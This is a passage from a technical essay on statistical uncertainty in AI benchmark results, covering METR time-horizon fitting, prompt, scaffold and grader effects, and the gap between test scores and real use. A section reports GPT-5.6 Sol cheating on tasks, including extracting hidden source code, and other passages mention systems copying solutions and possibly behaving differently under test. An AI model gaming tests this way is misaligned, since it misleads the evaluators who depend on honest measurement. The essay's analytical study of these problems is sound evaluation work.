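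For Claude Opus 4.6, the results differ by a factor of about 1.5 at the 50% horizon and 2 at the 80% horizon. Most alternatives lower the 50% horizon, by up to 35% for recent systems, and raise the 80% horizon, by up to 100%. Older systems have results on both sides of their horizons, so the choice of curve usually matters less for them.

Failures on easy tasks account for much of the spread. Under maximum likelihood, a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% lowers the log-likelihood about ten times as much as a failure on a task with a predicted rate of 50% (6.9 against 0.69). Failures on easy tasks therefore make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR demonstrated this by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although the change improved the model's record, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours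 to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours.

Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve that can only fall as tasks get longer. METR did not use one at first because it wanted a method that was easy to follow, had too few tasks to estimate many more parameters, and needed about 300,000 fits to reproduce its results. These reasons are sensible, but they don't show that the logistic curve is correct. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies the method to mathematical programming puzzles, also describes the logistic curve as a convenient form, not an account of how reasoning fails.

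### Choosing a curve by its predictions

An analyst can choose between curves by cross-validation, fitting each curve to part of the data and scoring its predictions on the rest. METR left out one task family at a time, fitted each AI system's curve to the remaining families and predicted the system's results on the missing one. Leaving out whole families matters because a curve fitted to some tasks in a family has an unfair advantage in predicting results on the others.

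The logistic curve with a common slope predicted best, by both squared error and likelihood. AI systems may differ in slope, but METR has too little data on each to estimate the differences well, and the errors in separately estimated slopes hurt predictions more than assuming that all slopes are equal. Barry first tried pulling the slopes towards their average, and predictions kept improving the harder he pulled.

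METR's figures imply that the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is about 8.4 hours under the common-slope curve, 30% below the official value.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026) independently confirmed the finding in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They divided 79 task families into five groups, predicted each group from the other four, and compared the curves on 12 measures of predictive accuracy. The common slope performed best on 11. The exception was a measure of the 50% horizon that weighted every task equally, but the common slope performed best on the same measure under two other weightings.

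They then relaxed another assumption, that difficulty for AI systems rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Their first statistical model replaces the straight line with a flexible rising curve that all systems share. Their second uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each task's difficulty and each AI system's ability. Both scored better on average than the common-slope logistic curve on every reported measure. In their results, tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore requires much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

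*BRIDGE* (2026) also estimated task difficulty from AI systems' results, across several benchmarks, and found it linear in the logarithm of the time humans take. The two findings are compatible if the line fits reasonably well over the whole range but poorly between 2 and 30 minutes.

For the strongest AI systems, Nguyen and Fithian's curves nearly coincide with the common-slope logistic curve. This supports the common slope less than it may seem to, because all three statistical models assume it. Cross-validation is also limited here because it scores predictions over the whole suite, most of which gives little information about where a system like Claude Opus 4.6 drops below 50%. Several of METR's other curves also predicted about as well as its official one.

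### Private tasks and uncertain human times

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so they could have appeared in an AI system's training data. When METR used only the private tasks, most 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The main reason was its strong performance on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks that are all public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks of this type.

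If the high RE-Bench scores are legitimate, the 40% drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can move the result. The bootstrap already accounts for this, so adding the drop as a separate error would count the same uncertainty twice. If the AI system had seen the solutions, the drop would correct for bias, which the bootstrap does not cover.

The human times are a bigger problem. METR uses the geometric mean of the times of people who completed a task, or an expert's estimate if nobody did. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, only five have measured times. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true time, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded times probably have times that are too high, just as many of the top scorers in an exam were lucky. This probably inflates the 50% horizons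 of the strongest systems.

As a simple test, METR capped all human times at eight hours, which cut recent 50% horizons by 10–15%. It also used simulation–extrapolation (SIMEX), which adds more random error to the human times, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates the trend back to zero error. For Claude Opus 4.6, doubling the variance of the error raised the horizon by a factor of about 1.56 in the fitted trend. Dividing by this factor to remove the original error lowers the estimate from 12 hours to about 7.6 hours, a cut of 36%.

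METR estimates that the cut for Claude Opus 4.6 is likely 25–40% with its current curve, but says it can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%. The projection goes beyond any data, and the individual simulations ranged from no change to a rise of 150%.

Some choices about how to measure human task times are conventions with no correct answer. Kwa notes that an arithmetic mean would make the average task time about 25% longer. Counting failed human attempts as evidence that a task takes longer would also lengthen the times, and hiring faster engineers would shorten them. Anyone comparing horizons from two suites needs to know which conventions each one used.

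### Does the interval already cover the choice of curve?

Barry concludes in METR's note that reasonable modeling choices generally keep the estimate inside the published interval. This is true for Claude Opus 4.6, but it does not show that the interval covers error from the choice of statistical model. The alternative estimate comes from the same limited set of tasks, so it has sampling noise too. If changing the curve lowers the estimate, the whole interval moves down with it.

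Time horizons vary by multiples, so the arithmetic is easier with logarithms. Suppose an estimate is 12 hours with a 95% interval of 6 to 24 hours, a factor of two each way. (The real interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wider and lopsided.) On the log scale, the half-width is ln 2 = 0.693, so the standard error is 0.693/1.96 = 0.354.

Suppose first that the alternative curves give values centred on the estimate, with the highest 1.5 times the lowest, and that every value in that range is equally likely on the log scale. The standard deviation on that scale is then ln 1.5/√12 = 0.117. Adding its square to the square of the sampling error and taking the square root gives a combined error of 0.373. The new 95% interval extends by a factor of e^(1.96 × 0.373), or about 2.08, on either side of the estimate, so the choice of curve adds little to the sampling error.

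The alternative estimates for recent AI systems, however, are mostly below the published value. A curve that cuts the estimate by 35% lowers it from 12 to 7.8 hours and shifts the interval from 6–24 to 3.9–15.6 hours. The new estimate is well inside the original interval, but the values between 3.9 and 6 hours are outside it. Widening the original interval to a factor of 2.08 would give 5.8–25 hours, which still excludes most of those values.

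If the published curve overstates the horizon by this much, the interval's centre is 1.2 standard errors too high, and a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value only about 77% of the time. Four times as many tasks of the same kind would halve the standard error, but if the curve's error stayed the same, the narrower interval would contain the true value only about 32% of the time. Longer tasks would help more than extra tasks of the existing kind, because they would show where success falls below 50%.

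Some re-analyses do give estimates outside METR's intervals, as Nguyen and Fithian found for the 50% horizons of some older AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. These systems are in the middle of the suite's range, where the data are plentiful but the straight line fits badly. The remark in METR's note is therefore fair for the curves that METR tried, but it doesn't hold in general.

Changing the curve can also alter a comparison between two systems. METR's official estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about twice that for GPT-5.2, the previous leader at about 6 hours. If the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 7.8 hours and the estimate for GPT-5.2 did not change, the ratio would fall to 1.3. The long-run trend is less sensitive, because a 35% cut equals about 0.6 of a doubling, or roughly 80 days of progress at the 131-day doubling time that METR calculated for the period since 2023.

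### The dispute over 80% horizons

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR overstates horizons at 80% success by roughly a factor of ten. He objects that tasks that take humans the same time differ greatly in difficulty for AI systems. METR's data support this. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest.

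This spread makes "80% success at one hour" ambiguous. Suppose an AI system's chances of success on three one-hour tasks are 95%, 80% and 35%. It succeeds 80% of the time on the task of middle difficulty, but only 70% of the time on a task picked at random. The horizon for a typical task is therefore longer than for a random one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated a horizon of about 21 minutes for a typical task and 0.8 minutes for a random one. METR had reported about 15 minutes, which Moss took to be a typical-task figure.

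Barry replied that the horizon should describe a random task, but that METR's method already comes close to this. METR fits its curve to the attempts on all tasks, so the spread in difficulty flattens the curve even without an explicit term for it. He also thought Moss had overstated the spread. As he recalled, only about 60% of the estimated human times were within a factor of three of the measured ones, and Moss's statistical model counts the estimation error as a difference in difficulty. Barry's Bayesian version gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems.

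Moss withdrew his description of METR's figure as a typical-task horizon, but doubted that METR's curve could capture the random-task horizon without explicitly averaging over difficulty. He also said his credible intervals are too narrow because he treated the human times as exact.

METR also fitted a local regression, which offers a check on the dispute. It assumes no S-shape and estimates the success rate at each length from results on tasks of similar length, so it describes a randomly chosen task of that length. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 of about 67 minutes by this method, against about 70 by the logistic curve. Such a small difference is hard to reconcile with a tenfold error, at least for this system. The check is rough because the regression uses half the data at each point and is still affected by errors in the human times.

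### Running all the reasonable analyses

In a multiverse analysis, the analyst lists the defensible options at each step, runs every combination and reports all the results. A specification curve plots these results in order of size and marks the options that produced each one. Both methods guard against an analyst trying many options and publishing only the most attractive result.

METR's note contains enough figures for a small multiverse analysis. The table gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in hours under four curves, two sets of tasks and two treatments of the human times. The columns with unadjusted times are calculated from METR's adjusted values and percentage changes, so they are approximate.

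| Curve | All tasks, unadjusted times | All tasks, SIMEX-adjusted | Private tasks, unadjusted times | Private tasks, SIMEX-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (official) | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| Logistic, 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
| Logistic, common slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Weibull | 11.2 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

The official value is the highest of the 16, and the median is about 7.1 hours. The lowest values are close to the lower end of METR's published interval, and their own intervals would extend well below it.

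The effects also don't simply multiply when the changes are combined. On the full suite, the common slope lowers the official estimate by 30%, and the adjustment for human times lowers it by 36%. If these effects were independent, both changes together would give about 5.4 hours. The actual result is 7.9 hours, because the adjustment lowers the common-slope estimate by only 6%. The two changes seem to remove much of the same distortion, so testing them separately and adding up their effects would greatly overstate the total.

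A multiverse does not give probabilities. The 16 results share the same AI system and overlapping data, and half of them exclude public tasks only because the table includes both options equally often. Adding five more curves similar to the Weibull would shift the median without adding evidence. Some options may also be poor, as Barry warns that he did not spend long on each curve and may have set some up badly.

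Other options change the quantity being estimated. When Kwa and colleagues gave partial credit instead of counting each attempt as a success or failure, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from about one hour to nearly two. They think this overstates the horizon, because an average score of 0.5 is easier to reach than human-level performance in half of the attempts. The two-hour figure estimates a different quantity from the one-hour figure, so it should not widen the one-hour figure's interval.

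### Weighting statistical models by fit

Model averaging combines the estimates from several statistical models and gives more weight to those that fit or predict better. The combined variance is the weighted average of the models' sampling variances plus the weighted variance of their estimates around the combined estimate.

For example, suppose the official estimate of 12.0 hours and the common-slope estimate of 8.4 hours get equal weight, and each has a 95% sampling interval of a factor of two in either direction. Averaging them on the log scale gives a combined estimate of 10.0 hours. The sampling variance is 0.125 and the variance between the estimates is 0.032, so the 95% interval is about a factor of 2.17 in either direction, or 4.6 to 22 hours. Averaging changes the centre of the interval as well as its width, whereas the calculation with a symmetric spread around 12 hours changes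 only the width.

The weights can look more exact than they are. Korenblit extended Moss's analysis by allowing for errors in the human times and compared shapes for the trend in horizons over time. Stacking, a method that chooses weights for their predictive accuracy, gave 64% of the weight to a trend that bends in early 2024 over a straight one. He says the two fit almost equally well and calls the result "a lean, not a clear win". The two shapes lead to different forecasts, and averaging them produces a forecast that neither supports.

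Averaging also can't correct an error that all the candidates share. If every curve uses human times that are too long, the average will be too high whatever the weights. Weighting is also harder for METR's horizons because the weights would reflect accuracy across the whole suite, while a strong system's horizon depends mostly on the longest tasks. When the estimates fall into two groups, reporting an estimate and interval for each group is more informative than reporting a single average between them.

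### Giving the data to several teams

The options an analyst considers reasonable reflect their training. Giving the same data to several teams adds options that one team would not consider, such as Nguyen and Fithian's shared flexible curve. METR had tried only separate flexible curves for each AI system, and these did not predict better than the common-slope logistic curve.

Analysts have done something like this informally with METR's public data. They mostly agree that horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but disagree about the horizons of individual systems and about horizons at 80% success. However, they decided on their own to re-analyze the data, often because they doubted the published result, and they read one another's work. A planned exercise would keep the teams apart until all had submitted an answer. It would also define the target quantity in advance, since much of the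 dispute between Moss and Barry was about what an 80% horizon means.

The spread between teams' results has no fixed confidence level, and it may be narrow only because the teams learned the same methods. Any fault in the data also affects their results. Teams working from METR's results depend on its human times, which are estimates for 26 of the 31 longest tasks. The only way to find out how far off those estimates are is to time more people on those tasks.

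## Measuring the effect of prompts, scaffolds and graders

Before fitting a curve or taking an average, an evaluator has to choose a prompt, a scaffold, a provider to run the AI system and a grader to mark its answers. Most published intervals hold these choices fixed, so two evaluators who choose differently can each have a sound interval that excludes the other's score. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay by the person who wrote OpenAI's blog post on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, criticizes comparisons of benchmark numbers produced "under fundamentally different conditions".

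Suppose that a system's score varies across set-ups with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that two evaluators, each using their own set-up, measure it with a standard error of 1 point. Sampling noise alone would put their scores more than 2.8 points apart about 5% of the time. The set-up effect raises this to about 54%. Larger tests make statistically significant differences more common, because the intervals shrink while the set-up effect stays the same size.

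*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tests ordinary confidence intervals on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two AI systems' answers. Three AI graders each graded 4,676 pairs of answers using five prompts, and Messing took the average over all 15 combinations as the true value. The 95% intervals from one grader and one prompt were about right with 100 pairs of answers, but with 2,000 pairs they contained the true value only 78% of the time.

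### Prompts

Evaluators have to choose a prompt and a temperature even for a simple multiple-choice test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four software libraries that run GPQA Diamond. Their prompts differ, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch ran OpenAI's gpt-oss with various prompts and temperatures, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%.

Epoch says the differences were not statistically significant on a test of 198 questions, and that scores varied about as much when it kept the implementation the same. The six-point range may therefore not be an effect of the settings. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports the range without a caveat.

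As a rough example, suppose five configurations scored 74%, 76%, 77%, 78% and 80% in one run each. The variance of these scores is 5 squared points. If run noise makes up half the variance of a single answer, as in the distribution Wang fitted, it alone gives each score a variance of about 4.5. Subtracting this leaves 0.5, so the estimated standard deviation of the configuration effect is only about 0.7 points.

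Measuring a prompt effect therefore requires several runs with each prompt, even at a temperature of zero. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) repeated each configuration 30 times and found that scores varied about as much at a temperature of zero as at 0.7.

Other changes to the prompt have clearer effects. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in several well-known tests without changing the correct answers, by adding typos, splitting words, putting quotation marks around the prompt, or paraphrasing. Across six multiple-choice tests, the most damaging word-level change lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by an average of 6.5 points, while the most damaging paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. For the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the most damaging kind of padding lowered accuracy by 21.6 points. These figures are for the worst change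 in each category, so a typical change does less harm.

Romanou and colleagues found that a single alteration changed the ranking of six open-weight systems in 63% of cases. They attribute about half of the variance in most open-weight systems' answers to the alterations, and more than a quarter of the variance in the two commercial systems' answers. They ran each version once, so they describe these shares as upper bounds that include noise between runs. This noise may also explain some of the changes in ranking.

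In Messing's results for MMLU, four prompts gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompt effects made up only 2.7% of the variance. By contrast, Romanou and colleagues attribute more than half of the variance on the same test to their alterations. One reason for the difference is that they measure variance in single answers, whereas Messing measures variance in an average over 200 questions and four prompts. If a typo turns some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, most of these changes cancel in the average. Typos are also a harsher change than a reworded instruction.

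The prompt share depends heavily on which prompts are included. Messing left out a fifth prompt, which did not tell the AI system to answer with a letter and therefore led to many cut-off responses. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt share from 2.7% to 70%. A defective prompt like this belongs in a list of faults, because averaging over it would mostly measure how often evaluators write defective prompts.

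For creative tasks the prompt can matter as much as the AI system. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 AI systems for uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 answers per prompt. They divided the variance among four sources:

| Source of variance | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
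|---|---|---|
| AI system | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Combination of system and prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated answers to the same prompt | 11% | 34% |

The combination row matters most for a ranking. If a prompt raises every system's score equally, the differences between scores stay the same, but if it helps some systems more than others, the ranking depends on the prompt. The 36% does not measure the effect of accidental differences in wording, because five of the ten prompts used deliberate strategies, such as giving the system a creative persona. All the prompts concerned the same bottle.

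### Scaffolds and providers

The scaffold has a larger effect on tests of agents. Epoch found that changing it moved the score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. Chance is unlikely to explain changes this large. With 500 tasks and scores of about 65%, the difference between two independent results has a standard error of 3 points.

The effect can be even larger for weak systems. Potatmitis and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 Nano, a small system, with ten strategies for organising its reasoning. Its average score over six tests ranged from 0.09 to 0.45 on a scale of 0 to 1. Some strategies call the system many more times than others, so part of this gap comes from extra computation.

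Messing estimated how much scaffolds change comparisons between systems on Terminal-Bench 2.0, using results for 17 AI systems and six scaffolds. After removing effects common to all systems, the effect of pairing a particular system with a particular scaffold had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. This variation alone gives the difference between two systems tested in one scaffold a 95% confidence interval of about ±9.7 points. The leaderboard's own intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of systems that are adjacent in the ranking, but they separate none once they also account for variation across tasks and scaffolds.

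A reader who plans to use the tested scaffold doesn't need that extra width. Epoch makes a related distinction, recommending a standard scaffold for comparing AI systems and leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what a system can do. These two kinds of test measure different things, so their scores need not agree.

Providers can cause even bigger differences, often through faults in their service. The open-weight model GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on GPQA Diamond through some providers and below 40% through others, according to The Decoder's reading of Epoch's charts. Epoch found providers that limited requests, returned empty answers or cut answers off before the advertised length. When Epoch ran gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock through an intermediary, the reasoning setting did not reach Bedrock, so all three reasoning levels performed the same.

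Epoch's scoring rule contributed to the spread. In this experiment, Epoch counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after three retries. For its public leaderboard, it normally makes sure no such errors remain before reporting a score. The low scores are useful to customers of those providers, but they are weak evidence of how well GLM-4.6 performs when the service works.

Missing tasks can also change a score. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks because of infrastructure problems. If a system scored 70% on the 477, its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on the other 23. These limits are more useful here than a standard error because they require no assumptions about the missing tasks.

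### How grader errors shift a score

A grader can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. Its sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the true success rate is θ, the rate that the grader reports will on average be:

observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978:

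θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. If an AI system's true success rate is 40%, then out of 100 answers this grader accepts 36 of the 40 correct ones and 18 of the 60 wrong ones, so the measured success rate is 54%. The correction gives (0.54 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.24/0.60 = 40%.

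This grader overstates true success rates below 75% and understates those above. It also shrinks differences between systems. A second system with a true rate of 60% would score 66%, so the true gap of 20 points would appear as 12.

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have also marked. The squared standard error of the corrected rate is approximately:

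[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + θ² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate on n test answers, a is the sensitivity and b the specificity. The calibration set has m₁ correct and m₀ wrong answers. Suppose the grader marked 1,000 test answers, and the calibration set has 100 answers that people marked correct and 100 that they marked wrong. The uncorrected result would be 54% ± 3.1, an interval that excludes the true rate of 40%. The corrected result is 40% ± 11. Even with unlimited test answers, the half-width would only fall to about 10, so extra money is better spent on human marking.

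Lee and colleagues add small-sample adjustments to this formula. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small. When it is zero, the grader accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, so no correction can recover the true rate.

False positives distort low rates especially. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with human labels, the model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs (87.1% sensitivity) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (96.8% specificity). The study redrew both percentages in each of 10,000 bootstrap repetitions, so its confidence intervals include the uncertainty in them.

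Suppose GPT-5.4 had labeled 10% of a large set of pairs as similar. The correction would lower this to 8.1%. But three false positives in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate of anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The corrected figure would be about 10% at the lower rate and about 1% at the higher one. Someone using a similar grader to estimate how often an AI system behaves harmfully could therefore be wrong by a large multiple.

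The correction also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates in the calibration set and the test. The proportion of correct answers can differ between the two, but the error rates might change if the test answers are harder or longer. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that reusing one calibration set to compare several AI systems also requires the grader's error rates to be the same for every system. If the grader's specificity is 90% for both of two systems but its sensitivity is 90% for one and 80% for the other, two systems that are each correct 60% of the time would be graded as 58% and 52% correct. A separate calibration sample for each system would reveal the problem.

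Using several graders reduces another part of the error. On 141 answers from AILuminate, a safety test, Messing found that the choice of grader accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score. Disagreements between graders over particular answers accounted for another 17%, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Three graders with three prompts would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding more prompts and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. However, graders that share a bias will agree on the wrong judgment, so human labels are still needed to detect bias.

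### Faulty tests in SWE-bench

Automated tests are graders too. In SWE-bench Verified, an AI system tries to fix a problem in real software, and hidden tests then check the result. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 tasks, out of the benchmark's 500, that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

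In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution need not have. One set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentioned, so a good solution with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One checked for three repairs when the description asked for one.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that o3 found hard, and amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If those tasks were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

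GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the description did not specify, along with the software release that introduced it. OpenAI found that every leading system it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions, so they had probably seen them in training. The faulty tests therefore penalised systems less if they had memorised the answers. Using the same sensitivity for every system cannot correct for this. More runs cannot either, because the same test rejects the same good solution every time.

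Removing the faulty tasks changes the score a lot. Suppose a system passes 375 of the 500 tasks, or 75%, including 10 of the 82 faulty ones. It therefore passes 365 of the other 418, or 87%. The 87% is also biased, because OpenAI looked for faults only among tasks that were hard for one of its own systems.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. A commenter quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited the whole set and considered 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The two figures need not conflict, since a task can be misleading without being impossible. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI systems, had already dropped the test after finding that some systems copied solutions from the projects' histories,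 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even with a perfect grader, someone has to decide what counts as success. In June 2026, METR published three 50% time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all from the same attempts. The system often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

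| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none published |

Suppose a system makes 100 attempts at tasks and succeeds honestly in 40, fails honestly in 30 and cheats in 30. Counting cheating as failure gives 40%, which is how often the system completes tasks within the rules. Counting it as success gives 70%, which is how often the system gets past the checks by any means. Discarding the 30 cheating attempts gives 57%, which is its success rate when it doesn't cheat.

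With a million attempts in the same proportions, the intervals would be tiny but the three percentages would be just as far apart. An interval from 40% to 70%, or from 5 to more than 270 hours, would have no confidence level because it isn't meant to contain any single quantity. The reader has to decide which rate matters. A company that wants work completed within its rules needs the first, while someone worried about systems that defeat controls can use the second.

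None of the rules directly measures how well GPT-5.6 Sol would have done if it had been unable to cheat. Sampling noise aside, counting cheating as failure gives a lower limit, since the system might have solved some of those tasks honestly, and counting it as success gives an upper limit. Discarding those attempts gives a fair estimate only if the tasks the system cheated on were as hard for it as others of the same length. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

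The choice of rule also affects rankings. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that at 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. For a system that rarely cheats, the three rules give nearly the same answer. METR considers none of its three figures robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it believes GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities on software and research tasks are not far beyond its rivals'.

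### When to treat a choice as random or fixed

Messing treats prompt wordings as random and AI systems and temperatures as fixed. A random choice is one of many interchangeable options, like the questions on a test, so the evaluator should try several and include their variance in the interval. A fixed choice is made for a reason, so the evaluator should state it and report results for each option separately.

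If the evaluator averages over S randomly chosen set-ups, whose effects have a standard deviation of τ, the standard error becomes √(sampling error² + τ²/S). With a sampling error of 1 point and τ of 3 points, one set-up gives a 95% half-width of ±6.2 points and five give ±3.3. For prompts, Wang's suggestion of redrawing such choices for each question leads to a method that takes less compute. If every question gets a prompt drawn at random from a large pool, the prompt effects average out over the questions and the ordinary standard error already includes them.

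The same choice can be random for one reader and fixed for another:

| Choice | Treat as random when | Treat as fixed when |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | the wordings ask for the same thing in the same format | a wording adds examples, a persona or a request to reason step by step |
| Scaffold | the claim covers scaffolds in general | the reader will use a particular one |
| Provider | the claim covers ordinary working services | the reader has chosen one |
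| Grader | several graders are equally acceptable stand-ins for human markers | the graders follow different standards |
| Treatment of cheating, errors or partial credit | never | always |

Faults such as cut-off answers or tests that require a function name that the task doesn't mention belong in neither column. The evaluator should fix them and rerun the affected tasks, or report bounds on their effect if that's impossible.

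The formula for random choices also fails if the publisher tried several set-ups and reported the best. With five prompts and τ of 3 points, the highest score is on average about 3.5 points above the mean, even without sampling noise. A wider interval around that score would still be centred too high, so the publisher needs to report all five results.

Estimating τ takes more set-ups than most evaluators try. If the effects are normally distributed and the evaluator has measured three scaffolds precisely, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half the estimate to six times it. With only three scaffolds, it is safer to report the three scores side by side, even if the reader would prefer one number.

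## Estimating the gap between the test and real use

A company that has settled on a prompt, a scaffold and a grader still doesn't know how often an AI system will succeed at the company's own work. The deployment gap is the success rate in real use minus the test score. If a system scores 75% on a test and completes 58% of the company's tasks, the gap is −17 points. At another company with simpler tasks, the same system might complete 80%, a gap of +5 points. Because the gap varies between companies, an evaluator has to decide whose tasks to include, over what period, and what counts as success before estimating it.

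### Where the gap comes from

Test tasks are rarely a random sample of real work. According to METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons, benchmark developers mostly write tasks that AI systems can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. METR's own tasks also tend to have clear goals and need little background knowledge, while a working programmer often needs to know a large body of existing code. Automatic grading adds another bias, because companies train their systems heavily on tasks that can be graded automatically. METR therefore finds it hard to write such tasks without overstating performance in real use.

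In AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, David Rein of METR gives three reasons for the focus on software. It matters for the risks that METR studies, AI companies concentrate on it, and programs can check the results. He accepts that this focus overstates what AI systems can do in fields that the companies neglect. When METR applied its method to tasks that involve looking at a computer screen and using it, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. A five-hour horizon for software would then correspond to between 3 and 7.5 minutes for screen tasks.

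Users can also make a task harder than its test version by giving vague instructions, or easier by correcting the system halfway through. None of METR's tasks involves repeated exchanges with a human, so their results can't show which effect is larger.

Success can also mean something different in real use. Code that passes a test may be too untidy for a software team to accept. METR points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. A 50% time horizon of two hours therefore doesn't mean a company can hand its two-hour tasks to the system.

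Even an accurate estimate goes out of date, because developers update their systems and users change what they ask for. Some programmers told METR that they now choose different kinds of tasks because they have AI agents to help them.

Finally, an AI system may recognise a test and behave differently from how it behaves in real use.

### Why more test questions don't shrink it

Extra questions narrow the interval around the test score, but they leave the deployment gap unchanged, just as they leave set-up effects unchanged.

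Suppose a system's success rate is 70% on questions like those on the test and 65% in real use. With 200 independent questions, the 95% interval for the test score contains the real-use rate about 66% of the time, but with 2,000 questions this falls to about 0.2%.

To learn about the gap, the evaluator needs data from real use or an assumption that stands in for them.

### Auditing a sample of live cases

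The most direct method starts from a log of real tasks. An automatic grader scores every task, and people check a random sample. Prediction-powered inference combines the two sets of scores:

success rate = average automatic score on all tasks + average of (human score − automatic score) on audited tasks

Suppose the automatic score is 70% on 5,000 logged tasks. On 100 audited tasks, the human scores are on average 12 points lower, and the differences have a standard deviation of 45 points. The estimate is 70 − 12 = 58%. Its standard error combines the noise in both averages:

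√(0.7 × 0.3/5,000 + 0.45²/100) = 0.045

The result is 58% ± 8.9. If every score is pass or fail, these figures correspond to the grader wrongly passing about 17 audited tasks and wrongly failing 5.

Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the audits. Unlimited logged tasks would reduce the half-width only to about 8.8, while 330 audits would reduce it to 5. The logged scores don't save much human work here, because the 100 human scores alone would give 58% ± 9.7.

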